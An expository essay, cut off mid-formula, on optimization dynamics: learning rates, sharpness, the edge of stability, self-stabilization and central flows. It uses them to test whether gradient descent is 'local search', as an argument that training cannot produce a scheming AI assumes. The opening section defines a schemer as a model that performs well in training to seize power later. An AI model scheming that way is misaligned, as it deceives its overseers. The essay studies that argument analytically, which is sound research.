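# Large learning rates, momentum and the edge of stability: is gradient descent local search?

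## What it means to call gradient descent local search

Gradient descent is the method behind nearly all training of neural networks. A network has a large number of adjustable parameters, its weights, and the training set supplies examples of what it should do. The loss L(w) is a single number that measures how badly the network with weights w does on those examples. One can picture L as a landscape over the space of all possible weights, with a height at every point. The gradient ∇L(w) is the vector of partial derivatives of that height, and it points in the direction of steepest ascent. Gradient descent starts from random weights and repeats one update many times:

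w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here η is the learning rate, or step size, a positive number that the person running the training picks. The name "step size" is slightly misleading because the distance the weights move is η times the length of the gradient, as a course at the University of British Columbia teaches. The same η therefore moves the weights farther where the slope is steeper.

Calculating the gradient over the whole training set takes a lot of compute, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a minibatch, a small random sample of the examples drawn anew for each update. Full-batch gradient descent, which uses every example for every update, is rare in practice but has the cleanest theory.

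Some writers on AI risk argue that gradient descent may be unable to produce a schemer, meaning a model that performs well in training as a means to gain power later for goals of its own. They reason that gradient descent is a form of local search, which can reach a model only through many small changes that each improve performance, and that half-formed scheming would bring no improvement. The philosopher Carlsmith writes in *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes* that SGD cannot "hop" to a goal that would earn more reward, but has to move towards it through tiny changes to the weights, guided by gradients which show that such changes would help. Carlsmith does not rule out a gradual path to a schemer. But the word "local" in this argument covers several claims, and some could be false while others are true.

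### Local information, short steps, monotone descent

In computer science, a local search method keeps one candidate solution, checks a neighbourhood of it for something better, moves there, and stops when it finds no improvement. *The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues, 2020) treats gradient descent as a special case of a continuous version of local search. The paper also states the fact that gradient descent relies on, which is that the negative gradient is the direction of steepest descent in some sufficiently small neighbourhood of the current point. The update formula does not show how small that neighbourhood must be, or whether an actual update stays inside it.

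The formula computes each update using only derivatives at points already visited, which is called *local information*. Chewi (2026), in *Lectures on Optimization*, models this with an oracle that takes a point and returns only the function's value and gradient there. Consider functions on the d-dimensional unit cube whose values cannot change faster than some fixed rate K. Chewi shows that, in the worst case, any deterministic algorithm that queries values needs at least about (K/2ε)^d queries to come within ε of the minimum, and similar results hold when the oracle also returns gradients. With K = 1 and ε = 0.05, that is about 10^d queries, which is infeasible for even a tiny network. We should therefore not expect gradient descent to survey the whole landscape and pick the best model in it. However, an algorithm with only local information may still take very large steps.

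All the usual optimizers for neural networks use only local information, so that sense of "local" is hardly in dispute. The other two senses concern movement. *Short steps* means that each update is small compared with the valleys and ridges of the loss around it. *Monotone descent* means that no update increases the loss. The argument about schemers needs something like both, since it refers to tiny changes and to improvement at each one.

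There is an idealized process for which all three hold. Shrink η towards zero while taking proportionally more updates, and the jagged path of gradient descent tends to a smooth curve, the *gradient flow*, which obeys the differential equation

dw/dt = −∇L(w)

By the chain rule, the loss changes along this curve at the rate −‖∇L(w)‖², the negative of the gradient's squared length, so it can never rise. Applying Euler's method to the equation gives gradient descent, which follows the current direction in a straight line for a time η and then recomputes it. Where the flow ends depends on where it starts. Chewi cites a classical theorem of Łojasiewicz that the flow converges if the loss is real analytic (a strong form of smoothness) and the path stays bounded. The end point is then a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, but it need not be the point of lowest loss.

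A landscape with a single weight x is enough to show how the three senses differ. Let L(x) = x⁴/4 − x²/2. Its graph looks like a rounded W, with minima at x = −1 and x = 1, both at height −0.25, and a ridge at x = 0 of height 0. Gradient flow ends at 1 from any positive x and at −1 from any negative x. The *basin* of a minimum is the region from which gradient flow ends there, so the basin of the minimum at 1 is the positive numbers. The ridge is a *barrier*, a region of higher loss that separates one basin from another.

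If gradient descent starts at x = 2, the loss is 2 and the gradient, x³ − x, is 6. With η = 0.05, the first update moves the weight to 1.7 and the second to about 1.54, and the weight continues down toward 1, as it does under gradient flow. With η = 0.5, the first update gives 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1. This step carries the weight across the nearer valley and the ridge to the bottom of the far valley, where the gradient is zero and the weight stays. The update used only the gradient at the starting point, and the loss fell from 2 to −0.25, so the run satisfied the conditions of local information and monotone descent. It did not take short steps, and it ended in a basin that gradient flow from the same start never enters.

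This example shows that a run can, in principle, leave the basin where it began even if the loss falls at every update. The numbers are contrived, so they are not evidence that real networks behave this way.

Steps can also be short without each one lowering the full loss. Suppose a model has one weight, x, and two training examples with losses (x − 1)² and (x + 1)². The full loss is their average, x² + 1, so at x = 0.5 it decreases as x moves left. But a minibatch containing only the first example has a gradient of −1, which moves x to the right. With a learning rate of η = 0.01, x moves to 0.51 and the full loss rises from 1.25 to 1.2601. A smaller η would shrink the rise but not remove it. Momentum, which adds a decaying sum of past gradients to the update, can also carry the weights uphill in small steps.

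These pictures can mislead when there are many dimensions. On a line, a ridge between two valleys blocks every route between them. With billions of weights, there may be a low path around high ground on the straight line between two points, so a barrier separates them only if it blocks every path. Carlsmith allows for a similar possibility, that a sufficiently high-dimensional space might let SGD "find a way" to a schemer.

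### Curvature and the threshold 2/η

How large η can be before the steps stop being short depends on how strongly the loss curves. In one dimension, the second derivative measures this curvature. With many weights, its place is taken by the *Hessian* H(w), the matrix of all second partial derivatives of the loss. Each eigenvector of the Hessian is a direction in weight space, and its eigenvalue is the curvature along that direction. The largest eigenvalue, called the *sharpness*, is the greatest curvature in any direction. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) uses the word strictly in this sense. Other researchers have used it for various quantities meant to predict how well a network does on new data, but the paper does not claim that its sharpness predicts this.

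The link between sharpness and learning rate comes from the simplest valley there is, a parabola L(x) = ½ax² + bx + c with curvature a > 0. Its minimum lies at x* = −b/a, and its gradient at x is a(x − x*). Put that into the update and subtract x* from both sides:

x_new − x* = (1 − ηa)(x_old − x*)

So each update multiplies the error, the signed distance from the minimum, by the fixed number 1 − ηa. After t updates the error is (1 − ηa)^t times what it was at the start, and everything depends on the size of that multiplier. While ηa is less than 1, the multiplier lies between 0 and 1, and the weight slides towards the bottom without crossing it. For ηa between 1 and 2 the multiplier is negative but smaller than 1 in size. Each update then overshoots and lands on the opposite wall, though lower than before. Once ηa exceeds 2, the multiplier is below −1: each update lands higher on the opposite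 wall than the last, and the error grows exponentially. Gradient descent on a parabola therefore diverges when

a > 2/η

This value, 2/η, is the *stability threshold* of plain gradient descent. Adding momentum changes the formula. Gradient flow has no threshold, because its error on the same parabola decays as e^(−at) however large a is.

It is worth noticing the order in which things fail as η grows. Bouncing from wall to wall begins at η = 1/a, half the rate at which the loss starts to rise. In the range between, monotone descent is intact while the steps are already as wide as the valley. At exactly η = 2/a the weight jumps back and forth for ever between two points at the same height. Fearnley and colleagues define two ways to decide that gradient descent has finished, and this case separates them. One is to stop when the next update no longer lowers the loss appreciably, and the other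 is to stop when the next update hardly moves the weights. The bouncing weight passes the first test at once and never passes the second. (As computational problems, finding a point that passes the one test and finding a point that passes the other turn out to be equivalent on a bounded domain.)

In several dimensions, a quadratic loss splits into separate parabolas, one along each eigenvector of the Hessian, and gradient descent moves along each one independently. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a two-dimensional bowl of curvatures 20 and 1, which forms a long valley with steep sides. The sharpness is the larger curvature, 20, so the critical learning rate is 2/20 = 0.1. They run gradient descent with learning rates just below and just above this value.

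| | η = 0.09 | η = 0.11 |
|---|---|---|
| Stability threshold 2/η | 22.2 | 18.2 |
| Multiplier along the sharp direction (curvature 20) | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| Multiplier along the flat direction (curvature 1) | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Size of a sharp-direction error of 1 after 20 updates | 0.01 | 38 |
| Size of a flat-direction error of 1 after 20 updates | 0.15 | 0.10 |

At η = 0.09 both errors shrink. At η = 0.11 the error in the sharp direction grows, while the error in the flat direction shrinks slightly faster than before. One sharp direction is enough to make the whole run diverge, so it limits the learning rate for all the others.

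Divergence may not show in the loss at first. If the run at η = 0.11 starts with an error of 1 along the valley and 0.01 across it, the loss falls from 0.501 to about 0.087 over the first ten updates, because progress along the valley outweighs the growing oscillation across it. After that, the oscillation contributes most of the loss, which rises to about 1.47 by the twentieth update.

### What the descent lemma guarantees

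A neural network's loss is not quadratic, and the classical theory handles this with an inequality. Suppose that no curvature anywhere in the landscape, upward or downward, exceeds S. Then for any move from w to w′ the loss obeys

L(w′) ≤ L(w) + ∇L(w)·(w′ − w) + (S/2)‖w′ − w‖²

The first two terms on the right are the straight-line prediction from the slope, and the last is the most that curvature can add to it. For a gradient descent update, w′ − w is −η∇L(w), and substituting this gives the *descent lemma*:

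L(w′) ≤ L(w) − η(1 − ηS/2)‖∇L(w)‖²

The bracket is positive exactly when η < 2/S. *Rod Flow* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) states the lemma under this condition. Below that rate, every update from a point with a nonzero gradient lowers the loss. The guaranteed drop is largest at η = 1/S and falls to zero as η approaches 2/S. The same quadratic reasoning is behind an old rule of thumb that sets the learning rate to one over the current sharpness.

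The parabola and the lemma both compare curvature with 2/η. The parabola's curvature is the same everywhere, but in the lemma S has to bound the curvature over the whole region that the update crosses, so knowing the sharpness at the current weights is not enough. In the W-shaped landscape, for example, the curvature 3x² − 1 is only 0.08 at x = 0.6, which is below 2/η for any learning rate under 25. Yet an update with η = 5 moves the weight to 2.52, where the walls are far steeper, and the loss rises from about −0.15 to 6.9.

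The lemma also isn't directly about basins. In one dimension, though, gradient descent can't cross a barrier if the learning rate is below 1/S. The map from x to x − ηL′(x) then has a positive slope everywhere, so it preserves the order of points. It also leaves the top of the ridge fixed, so no point on the right of the ridge can land on the left. This argument fails for rates between 1/S and 2/S, although the loss still has to fall.

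When the learning rate exceeds 2/S, the descent lemma no longer guarantees that a step will lower the loss, but the step may still do so. The jump from 2 to −1 lowered the loss even though the curvature at its starting point was 11 and 2/η was only 4. On a quadratic, however, gradient descent above the threshold diverges from almost any starting point. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, call the set of weights where the sharpness is at most 2/η the "stable region", and say that traditional analyses assume the path stays inside it throughout. They add that the proofs usually assume bounded curvature across the whole landscape but generally need it only near the path. Even this weaker assumption often fails in deep learning, where training frequently crosses the boundary without becoming unstable, according to *A Journey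 to the Edge of Stability* (2026). The descent lemma therefore cannot explain why such runs don't diverge.

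## Full-batch gradient descent on CIFAR-10: the edge of stability

Cohen and colleagues trained networks with full-batch gradient descent and measured the sharpness during training. Because there is no minibatch noise, the loss can rise only if the step is too long.

Their main example is a small image classifier trained on 5,000 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes and automobiles. The network has two hidden layers of 200 units each and about 657,000 weights. Every hidden unit applies tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, to a weighted sum of its inputs. They tried two losses. Mean squared error compares the ten outputs with a target of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. Cross-entropy, a common choice for classifiers, is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class.

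### From smooth descent to the edge

In the run with mean squared error and η = 2/600, the stability threshold 2/η was 600. The sharpness dipped briefly, then rose for the rest of training without reaching the threshold. Cohen and colleagues call this rise *progressive sharpening*. They saw it in nearly every network they trained, as long as the sharpness was below 2/η.

They then trained the same network with η = 0.01, which lowers the threshold to 200, and paused the run when the sharpness reached it. After resuming, they tracked the weights along the top eigenvector of the Hessian, the direction in which the loss curves most steeply. The weights swung along it in widening swings, as they would on a parabola too steep for the learning rate. This growth can be slow when the sharpness is only a little over the threshold. At a sharpness of 202, for example, the multiplier 1 − ηa is −1.02,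 and a swing grows about 70 times wider over 215 updates. The loss kept falling smoothly while the swings were too small to affect it, then spiked around 215 updates after the sharpness crossed the threshold.

The real network recovered, whereas a run on a parabola would have kept diverging. Over the first 1,000 updates after the crossing, the loss kept falling overall, although some updates raised it. The sharpness stopped climbing and hovered at or just above 200. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the *edge of stability*. Jastrzębski and colleagues had in effect conjectured it in 2020, but had run no full-batch experiments. The next section covers why the swings stop growing.

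### Is 2/η really what stops the rise?

Cohen and colleagues repeated the experiment with both losses and a range of learning rates, since a single run that levels off at 200 could be a coincidence. In each run that reached the threshold, the loss fell steadily until the sharpness crossed 2/η and then became erratic, while the sharpness settled near that run's value of 2/η. The sharpness hovered very slightly above the threshold under mean squared error and somewhat further above it under cross-entropy. The next five eigenvalues of the Hessian also rose and levelled off, most of them near 2/η, though some levelled off below it under cross-entropy.

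A stronger test is to change the stability threshold, 2/η, during a run. A network trained with η = 2/200 until it was at the edge of stability, and at iteration 6,000 η was cut to 2/300. The sharpness immediately began to rise and stopped only when it reached the new threshold of 300. So the larger learning rate had been keeping the weights out of sharper regions of the landscape. The same thing happened in a convolutional network, and with either loss.

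*Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) reports similar interventions in minibatch training, using a measure of curvature suited to minibatches. Raising the threshold usually restarted the sharpening, but not if the network had already effectively converged. The effect might also appear in language models, because their developers usually lower the learning rate during pretraining, which raises 2/η. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) measures how much the predictions of five such models change when random noise is added to the weights, as a proxy for sharpness. The proxy rose during training in all five, which fits the explanation, but sharpness might have risen without the lower learning rate.

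Cohen and colleagues also tested whether curvature alone could explain the behavior at the edge. At six points in a training run, they replaced the real loss with its quadratic approximation, which has the same value, slope and curvature at the current weights, and continued gradient descent on that. Before the edge, the two loss curves nearly coincided. At the edge, the run on the approximation quickly diverged, while the real run kept making progress. Features of the loss that the quadratic approximation leaves out must therefore prevent divergence.

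### The price of staying stable

Gradient descent can avoid the edge of stability if the learning rate is so small that the sharpness never reaches 2/η. At such a rate, the tanh network with cross-entropy took 3,700 iterations to finish training, compared with 1,000 at a larger one. That slowdown is manageable, but it is much worse for bigger networks.

Cohen and colleagues showed this by training three standard image classifiers on all of CIFAR-10. Two were versions of VGG, a plain stack of convolutional layers, and the third was a ResNet, which adds shortcuts between layers. They first approximated gradient flow with the Runge–Kutta method, a more accurate alternative to Euler's method, and shortened its steps wherever the sharpness was high. This gave them the highest sharpness on the smooth path, and hence the largest η that would remain stable along it. They had to stop two of the runs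 early because they became too slow. "BN" in the table stands for batch normalization, a layer that rescales a network's internal signals using their statistics over a group of examples.

| | VGG with BN | VGG without BN | ResNet with BN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness at the start | 6.38 | 0.64 | 1.07 |
| Highest sharpness under gradient flow | 2,227.6 | 2,461.8 | 760.6 |
| Training accuracy when the flow run ended | 99% | 37.1% | 43.2% |
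| Largest stable η | 0.0009 | 0.0008 | 0.0026 |
| Updates needed at that η | 16,622 | 9,876 | 26,923 |
| A larger η that also works | 0.16 | 0.16 | 2.0 |
| Updates to the same accuracy at the larger η | 329 | 355 | 99 |

For the VGG with batch normalization, the larger rate is about 180 times the largest stable one and finishes in a fiftieth of the updates. It also leads through different terrain. With η = 0.16 the threshold is 12.5, so the sharpness levels off at less than 1% of the peak on the smooth path. (The sharpness figures come from 5,000 of the images, because measuring it on all of them would have cost too much.)

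Cohen and colleagues reproduced the pattern on the 5,000-image subset in eleven architectures with both losses. They also found it outside image classification, in a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models, trained to predict words in Wikipedia text. Gradient descent with momentum behaves similarly around its own threshold.

### Where the path leaves gradient flow

A run's *time* is the number of updates multiplied by η, so 100 updates at η = 0.01 and 50 at η = 0.02 both reach time 1. Cohen and colleagues measured the distance between the weights of gradient descent and gradient flow at equal times. For the tanh network, this distance stayed close to zero until the sharpness crossed 2/η, then immediately started to grow. Runs with different learning rates therefore followed nearly the same path at first, and those with the largest rates left it earliest.

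All three networks in the table behaved this way, but some others did not. The Transformer and a 20-layer linear network drifted away from the computed flow from the start, as did some networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and so put kinks in the loss. Where the loss has kinks, the flow may not be well defined. For the Transformer, at least, being below the threshold did not keep gradient descent on the smooth path.

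In *Continuous vs. Discrete Optimization of Deep Neural Networks*, published the same year, Elkabetz and Cohen (2021) argue that gradient descent can stay close to gradient flow in deep networks, which seems to conflict with the CIFAR-10 study. (This is Nadav Cohen; Jeremy Cohen led the CIFAR-10 study.) They treat gradient descent as Euler's method applied to gradient flow and bound its error with a theorem from numerical analysis. Each step departs slightly from the gradient flow path, and the gap then shrinks where the loss curves upwards and grows exponentially where it curves downwards, as on top of a ridge.

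A simple case shows how the bound works. Suppose both processes start from the same weights. Within a distance ε of the flow's path, let S bound the curvature, let G bound the length of the gradient, and let −m be the most negative curvature, with m > 0. Then gradient descent stays within ε of the flow up to time T if

η < εm / (SG(e^(mT) − 1))

The exponential factor in the denominator grows from about 1.7 when mT is 1 to about 485 million when mT is 20, at which point the bound is useless in practice. The bound's usefulness therefore depends mostly on how negative the curvature gets. Elkabetz and Cohen prove that for linear and ReLU-type networks started near zero, the curvature along the flow is far less negative than at arbitrary points in weight space, particularly towards the end of training. They call such paths "roughly convex".

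They also trained networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The networks had three layers of weights and 50 units in each hidden layer. They set the learning rate η to 0.001 and compared these runs with runs at learning rates 2, 5, 10 and 20 times smaller. At matching times, the weights differed little between runs compared with the distance they had travelled.

The two papers conflict less than they seem to. With η = 0.001 the stability threshold is 2,000, and Cohen and colleagues found that sharpness rises only a little in shallow networks or on easy data, so the MNIST runs probably never came near the edge. The tanh network on CIFAR-10 also followed the flow closely while it was below the edge. The bound also has S in its denominator, so it tightens as the sharpness grows. Elkabetz and Cohen note that standard gradient flow does not necessarily capture training with large steps.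 It is still disputed which learning rates are typical. Elkabetz and Cohen call 0.001 a standard choice, but for the VGG with batch normalization even that would be slightly too large for training to remain stable.

The departure from the flow may also be more gradual than the tanh runs suggest. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* estimates the error of the flow approximation at each update from how much the gradient changes between consecutive updates. For plain SGD, the error was well below 1% at low learning rates and climbed towards 100% as the rate approached the edge of stability. This error can become large before the run is unstable.

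### When sharpness rises, and when it does not

In 2021, Cohen and colleagues wrote that they did not know why progressive sharpening occurs. A small step along −∇L changes the sharpness S by about −η∇L·∇S. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) therefore states that sharpness rises whenever −∇L·∇S is positive, which means that the direction that lowers the loss also raises the sharpness. It is harder to explain why networks meet this condition so often. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), there are proofs for deep linear networks but still no quantitative explanation for realistic ones. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) proves that, in a tiny classifier, sharpness rises at every update until it passes 2/η, but only for η of at least 0.9 and a narrow range of starting weights.

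Using gradient flow, so that instability could not interfere, Cohen and colleagues found that sharpness rose more in deeper networks and with more training data. Task difficulty also seems to matter. When they fitted a small network to a wavy polynomial curve, the sharpness grew by a factor of 1.2 for a curve of degree 3, 3.2 for degree 4 and 63.5 for degree 5. *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025) confirms the effects of depth and dataset size. The evidence on width is less clear. Cohen and colleagues saw less sharpening in wider networks, which agrees with a theory of infinitely wide ones, but the 2025 paper does not list width as a key factor because of a discrepancy in width's effect. The VGG and ResNet runs show that standard architectures at practical widths can still sharpen a great deal.

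Under cross-entropy, sharpness usually drops again late in training. With two classes, the curvature of an example's loss with respect to the network's output is p(1 − p), where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. This is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. The Hessian is roughly the average, over examples, of p(1 − p) times a term that measures how strongly the output responds to the weights. That term keeps growing, but once the network is confident about most examples, p(1 − p) shrinks enough to outweigh the growth.

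Whether sharpness rises during training also depends on its initial value. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* covers three small networks trained on CIFAR-10 with large minibatches of 4,096 images, ten optimizers, and learning rates from 10⁻⁷ to nearly 10. At the lowest rates, sharpness ended below its initial value and the loss barely changed. At intermediate rates, sharpness ended above its initial value, and at high rates it settled at the threshold. If the threshold was below the initial sharpness, there was no progressive sharpening. Sharpness probably fell at the lowest rates because it dips before it rises within a single run, and those runs were short. Each had 200,000 updates, which at a rate of 10⁻⁶ amounts to a training time (learning rate times number of updates) of only 0.2.

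Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, warn more generally against taking rising sharpness as evidence that an optimizer prefers sharp regions. In a linear network that they solve exactly, minibatch SGD ends at the same sharpness (measured as the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues) wherever it begins, so sharpness rises or falls depending on whether it starts below or above that value. The final value depends on noise in the labels, which does not affect full-batch gradient descent in this way. They attribute the sharpening seen in full-batch runs to the slope of the landscape itself.

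Changing the objective can also change how sharpness evolves. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) finds that in adversarial training, which uses examples altered to mislead the network, sharpness rises at first and then oscillates with a downward trend. Progressive sharpening is very common in ordinary training, but it does not always happen.

### Which senses of "local" fail at the edge

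At the edge of stability, gradient descent repeatedly raises the loss, even with full batches. Cohen and colleagues tried to make the loss fall every time by applying the old rule of thumb and resetting η before each update to one over the current sharpness. This worked, but training was slower than with η fixed at one over the initial sharpness, even though the fixed η often raised the loss. The loss rises less in some networks than in others. In the 20-layer linear network, reaching the threshold caused only a brief blip in a loss that otherwise kept falling. An argument that relies on improvement at every update is therefore wrong about these runs, but one that relies on improvement over hundreds of updates may still hold.

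The steps are short except in directions where the curvature exceeds 1/η, and in those directions each update overshoots the bottom of the valley. These measurements do not show whether the overshooting ever moves a network into a different basin, because a run can leave the path of gradient flow and still end at the same minimum.

Gradient descent still uses only local information at the edge of stability, since the update rule is the same as before. The researchers computed the sharpness for their own analysis, and with η fixed, the updates did not use it.

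## Why training at the edge does not diverge

At the edge of stability, a feature of the loss missing from its quadratic approximation keeps gradient descent from diverging. *Self-Stabilization* (Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2023) traced it to the cubic term of the loss's Taylor expansion, which describes how the curvature changes from place to place.

### How the swings lower the sharpness

In a simple model, the loss surface is a valley whose floor runs along a coordinate v and whose walls are parabolas. At a distance x from the floor, the loss is ½S(v)x², and the curvature S(v) is larger where the valley is narrower. The slope across the valley, S(v)x, causes the bouncing. The loss also has a slope along the valley, ½x²S′(v), because at a fixed distance from the floor the wall is lower where the valley is wider. A gradient step from the wall therefore also moves the weights towards the wider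 part, while on the floor, where x is zero, the slope along the valley is zero too.

The same happens in a general loss. Let w̄ be a point on the valley floor, u the top eigenvector of the Hessian there, and S(w) the sharpness. At a displacement x along u, the gradient is

∇L(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + xS(w̄)u + ½x²∇S(w̄)

The first term is the slope at the floor. The second pushes the weights back across the valley, further each time if S exceeds 2/η. The third, which is missing from the quadratic approximation, moves the weights by −½ηx²∇S, a step of gradient descent on the sharpness. The pushes across the valley largely cancel because the displacement x changes sign at every update, but the pushes towards lower sharpness add up because x² is positive on both walls.

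Damian and colleagues call this feedback *self-stabilization*. While the swings are tiny, progressive sharpening raises S past 2/η. The swings then grow exponentially, as they would on a parabola, until their flattening effect outweighs the sharpening and S starts to fall. The swings are still large when S gets back to 2/η, so S falls well below it. While S is below 2/η, each swing is smaller than the last, so the flattening fades and sharpening takes over again.

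### One cycle in numbers

Two variables are enough to follow this: the displacement x and the excess sharpness y = S − 2/η. Let α = −∇L·∇S, which measures how strongly the ordinary slope raises the sharpness, and let β = ‖∇S‖². If α and β stay constant and smaller terms are ignored, each update gives

x_new = −(1 + ηy)x

y_new = y + η(α − ½βx²)

The first line uses the parabola's multiplier, 1 − ηS, with S = 2/η + y. In the second line, sharpening adds ηα to y and the swings subtract ½ηβx².

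With η = 0.01, the threshold is 200. If α = 100 and β = 200, the rules become x_new = −(1 + y/100)x and y_new = y + 1 − x². Without swings, the sharpness would rise by 1 per update, and swings of size 1 would hold it steady. The table shows a run that starts at the threshold with x = 0.1. The last column gives the height of the wall above the valley floor, ½Sx².

| Update | Displacement x | Sharpness S | Loss due to the swing |
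|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 200.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 209.9 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 0.58 | 219.0 | 36 |
| 24 | 1.19 | 220.5 | 156 |
| 28 | 2.40 | 213.9 | 616 |
| 31 | −3.06 | 194.8 | 913 |
| 37 | −0.72 | 169.6 | 44 |
| 50 | 0.016 | 181.5 | 0.02 |
| 69 | −0.002 | 200.5 | 0.0005 |

The sharpness peaks at update 24, just after the swings pass size 1. The swings keep growing until the sharpness drops below 200, and then collapse within about ten updates. A plot of the loss would show a sudden spike and an equally sudden recovery.

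The run returns to the threshold with a much smaller x than it started with, so the next cycle takes longer to build up and overshoots further. Damian and colleagues approximate the recursion by a smooth equation, equivalent to a classical model of predator and prey populations, in which every cycle repeats exactly. In their experiments on real networks, the cycles instead died down after a few rounds, and the weights settled into a steady bounce of size √(2α/β), which is 1 in this example. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Berthier, 2026) adds a term in x³ to a similar toy valley, which makes the walls lopsided, to reproduce this damping.

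Damian and colleagues tested more detailed versions of these equations on small networks, including fully connected and convolutional image classifiers trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and a two-layer Transformer that classifies the sentiment of sentences. With mean squared error, the equations closely predicted the loss, the sharpness and the distance from a reference path on which the sharpness never exceeds 2/η. They stopped each comparison when the second-largest eigenvalue reached 1.9/η, because the theory covers only one unstable direction.

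They also proved that gradient descent stays near this reference path, but only for a number of updates proportional to 1/(η√α), which is the timescale of a cycle and far shorter than a training run. The proof assumes that progressive sharpening occurs and that the fourth derivatives of the loss are small. The second assumption was often false for a ResNet and for logistic loss (cross-entropy with two classes). For those cases they replaced the parabolic walls with the measured cross-section of the valley, and the revised equations fitted every setting they tried. The revision also explains why sharpness often hovers above 2/η under cross-entropy, which happens when the walls rise faster than a parabola.

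### The central flow

Usually several eigenvalues reach the threshold, and the swings in different directions then interact, often chaotically. In their 2024 paper, Cohen, Damian and colleagues therefore derived an equation, the *central flow*, for the path's average over time rather than for the exact path.

Suppose again that only one direction is unstable. Let w̄ now be the average of the weights over nearby updates, so that x averages to zero. Averaging the expansion of the gradient leaves the first term as it is and removes the second. The third survives as ½σ²∇S, where σ² is the average of x², the variance of the oscillation. With time t counted in updates, the averaged weights follow

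dw/dt = −η(∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w))

The value of σ² is still unknown. Cohen, Damian and colleagues fix it by using an observation, that sharpness at the edge stays near 2/η. Under this equation the sharpness changes at the rate η(α − ½βσ²), which is zero only if

σ² = 2α/β

In the worked example σ² is 1, and x² averaged 0.99 over the 69 updates of the cycle, although the size of x ranged from 0.002 to 3.06. The two values agree because the sharpness ended almost where it began, so the flattening must have nearly cancelled the sharpening. Only the average of x² matters for the sharpness, not the timing of the swings.

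Substituting this σ² into the equation removes from −∇L exactly the part that would raise the sharpness. The result is gradient flow confined to the region where sharpness is at most 2/η. Inside that region, σ² is zero and the central flow is ordinary gradient flow. When the flow reaches the boundary, it slides along it, and it can leave the boundary again if −∇L points back inside. While it slides, the loss changes at the rate −η‖∇L‖² sin²θ, where θ is the angle between ∇L and ∇S. This rate is never positive, so the loss never rises along the central flow, though on the boundary it falls more slowly than it would under gradient flow from the same point.

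The weights sit on the valley walls, where the loss is on average σ²/η higher than on the floor. The measured loss is therefore the loss on the floor, which falls steadily, plus a part due to the swings, which causes the spikes. When several directions are unstable, a covariance matrix replaces σ². It is the only matrix that has no negative variances, keeps the curvature at or below 2/η in every direction, and is nonzero only in directions where the curvature equals 2/η.

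Since the derivation is informal, the case for the central flow rests on experiments. Cohen, Damian and colleagues ran it alongside gradient descent on six architectures. They trained a convolutional network, a ResNet and a Vision Transformer (a Transformer that reads an image as a sequence of patches) on a subset of CIFAR-10, and three sequence networks (an LSTM, a Transformer and Mamba) on a sorting task. They trained each network with mean squared error and again with cross-entropy.

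The weights of gradient descent generally stayed close to those of the central flow, and much closer than to those of gradient flow. The central flow also predicted the smoothed loss curve, and the network's outputs were generally the same under both gradient descent and the central flow. In one run of the Vision Transformer with η = 0.01, the first eigenvalue reached the threshold of 200 after about 2,900 updates and the second after about 3,600. Later, with three eigenvalues at the threshold, the swings looked erratic, but the central flow accurately predicted their variance in each direction. Just after the first crossing, gradient flow was briefly the better approximation, because the central flow starts to reduce sharpness at once, while a real run does so only after its swings have grown.

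The central flow approximated gradient descent less accurately as the learning rate increased. At very large rates, gradient descent sometimes diverged in the middle of training but the central flow never did, so self-stabilization can fail. The approximation was also less accurate with ReLU units and large spikes, and it was often better under mean squared error than under cross-entropy. The networks were small because computing the central flow takes a lot of computation. Cohen, Damian and colleagues expect the approximation to hold at larger scales, where the edge of stability looks much the same, but they could not test this.

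Berthier looks for a limit in which the central flow becomes exact by holding η fixed and making the slope along the valley floor weaker relative to the walls by a factor ε. Shrinking η to zero would not work, because 2/η would grow without bound and training would never reach the edge. With η fixed and ε small, the motion separates into bounces at every update, self-stabilization cycles over about 1/√ε updates, and a drift along the floor over about 1/ε updates. For ε = 0.0001, these scales are 1, 100 and 10,000 updates. As ε goes to zero, the drift should converge to the central flow. Berthier calls this a conjecture with strong supporting evidence, because the method does not bound the error. The method also assumes that the limiting path stays where sharpness is at most 2/η, which is false for some constructed losses.

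Other smooth models keep the size of the swings as a separate variable. The rod flow of Regis and Chewi tracks the midpoint between consecutive updates and the gap between them. *Edge Flow* (2026) reproduces the overshoot and damped oscillation of the sharpness, whereas the central flow holds the sharpness constant at 2/η. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) shows that averaging rod flow over the self-stabilization cycles gives the central flow. It also derives central flows for momentum and for Adam, which the 2024 paper did not cover.

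### Why an earlier correction stops short of the edge

Researchers had already tried to correct gradient flow for the size of the steps. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, start from the small gap between one update and gradient flow run for a time η. In that time, the flow moves the weights by

−η∇L + ½η²H∇L + …

A gradient descent update makes only the first of these moves. To find a flow that follows gradient descent more closely, one has to cancel the second, which means adding −½ηH∇L to the right-hand side of the flow equation. Because H∇L is half the gradient of ‖∇L‖², the corrected equation is still a gradient flow, on the modified loss

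L(w) + (η/4)‖∇L(w)‖²

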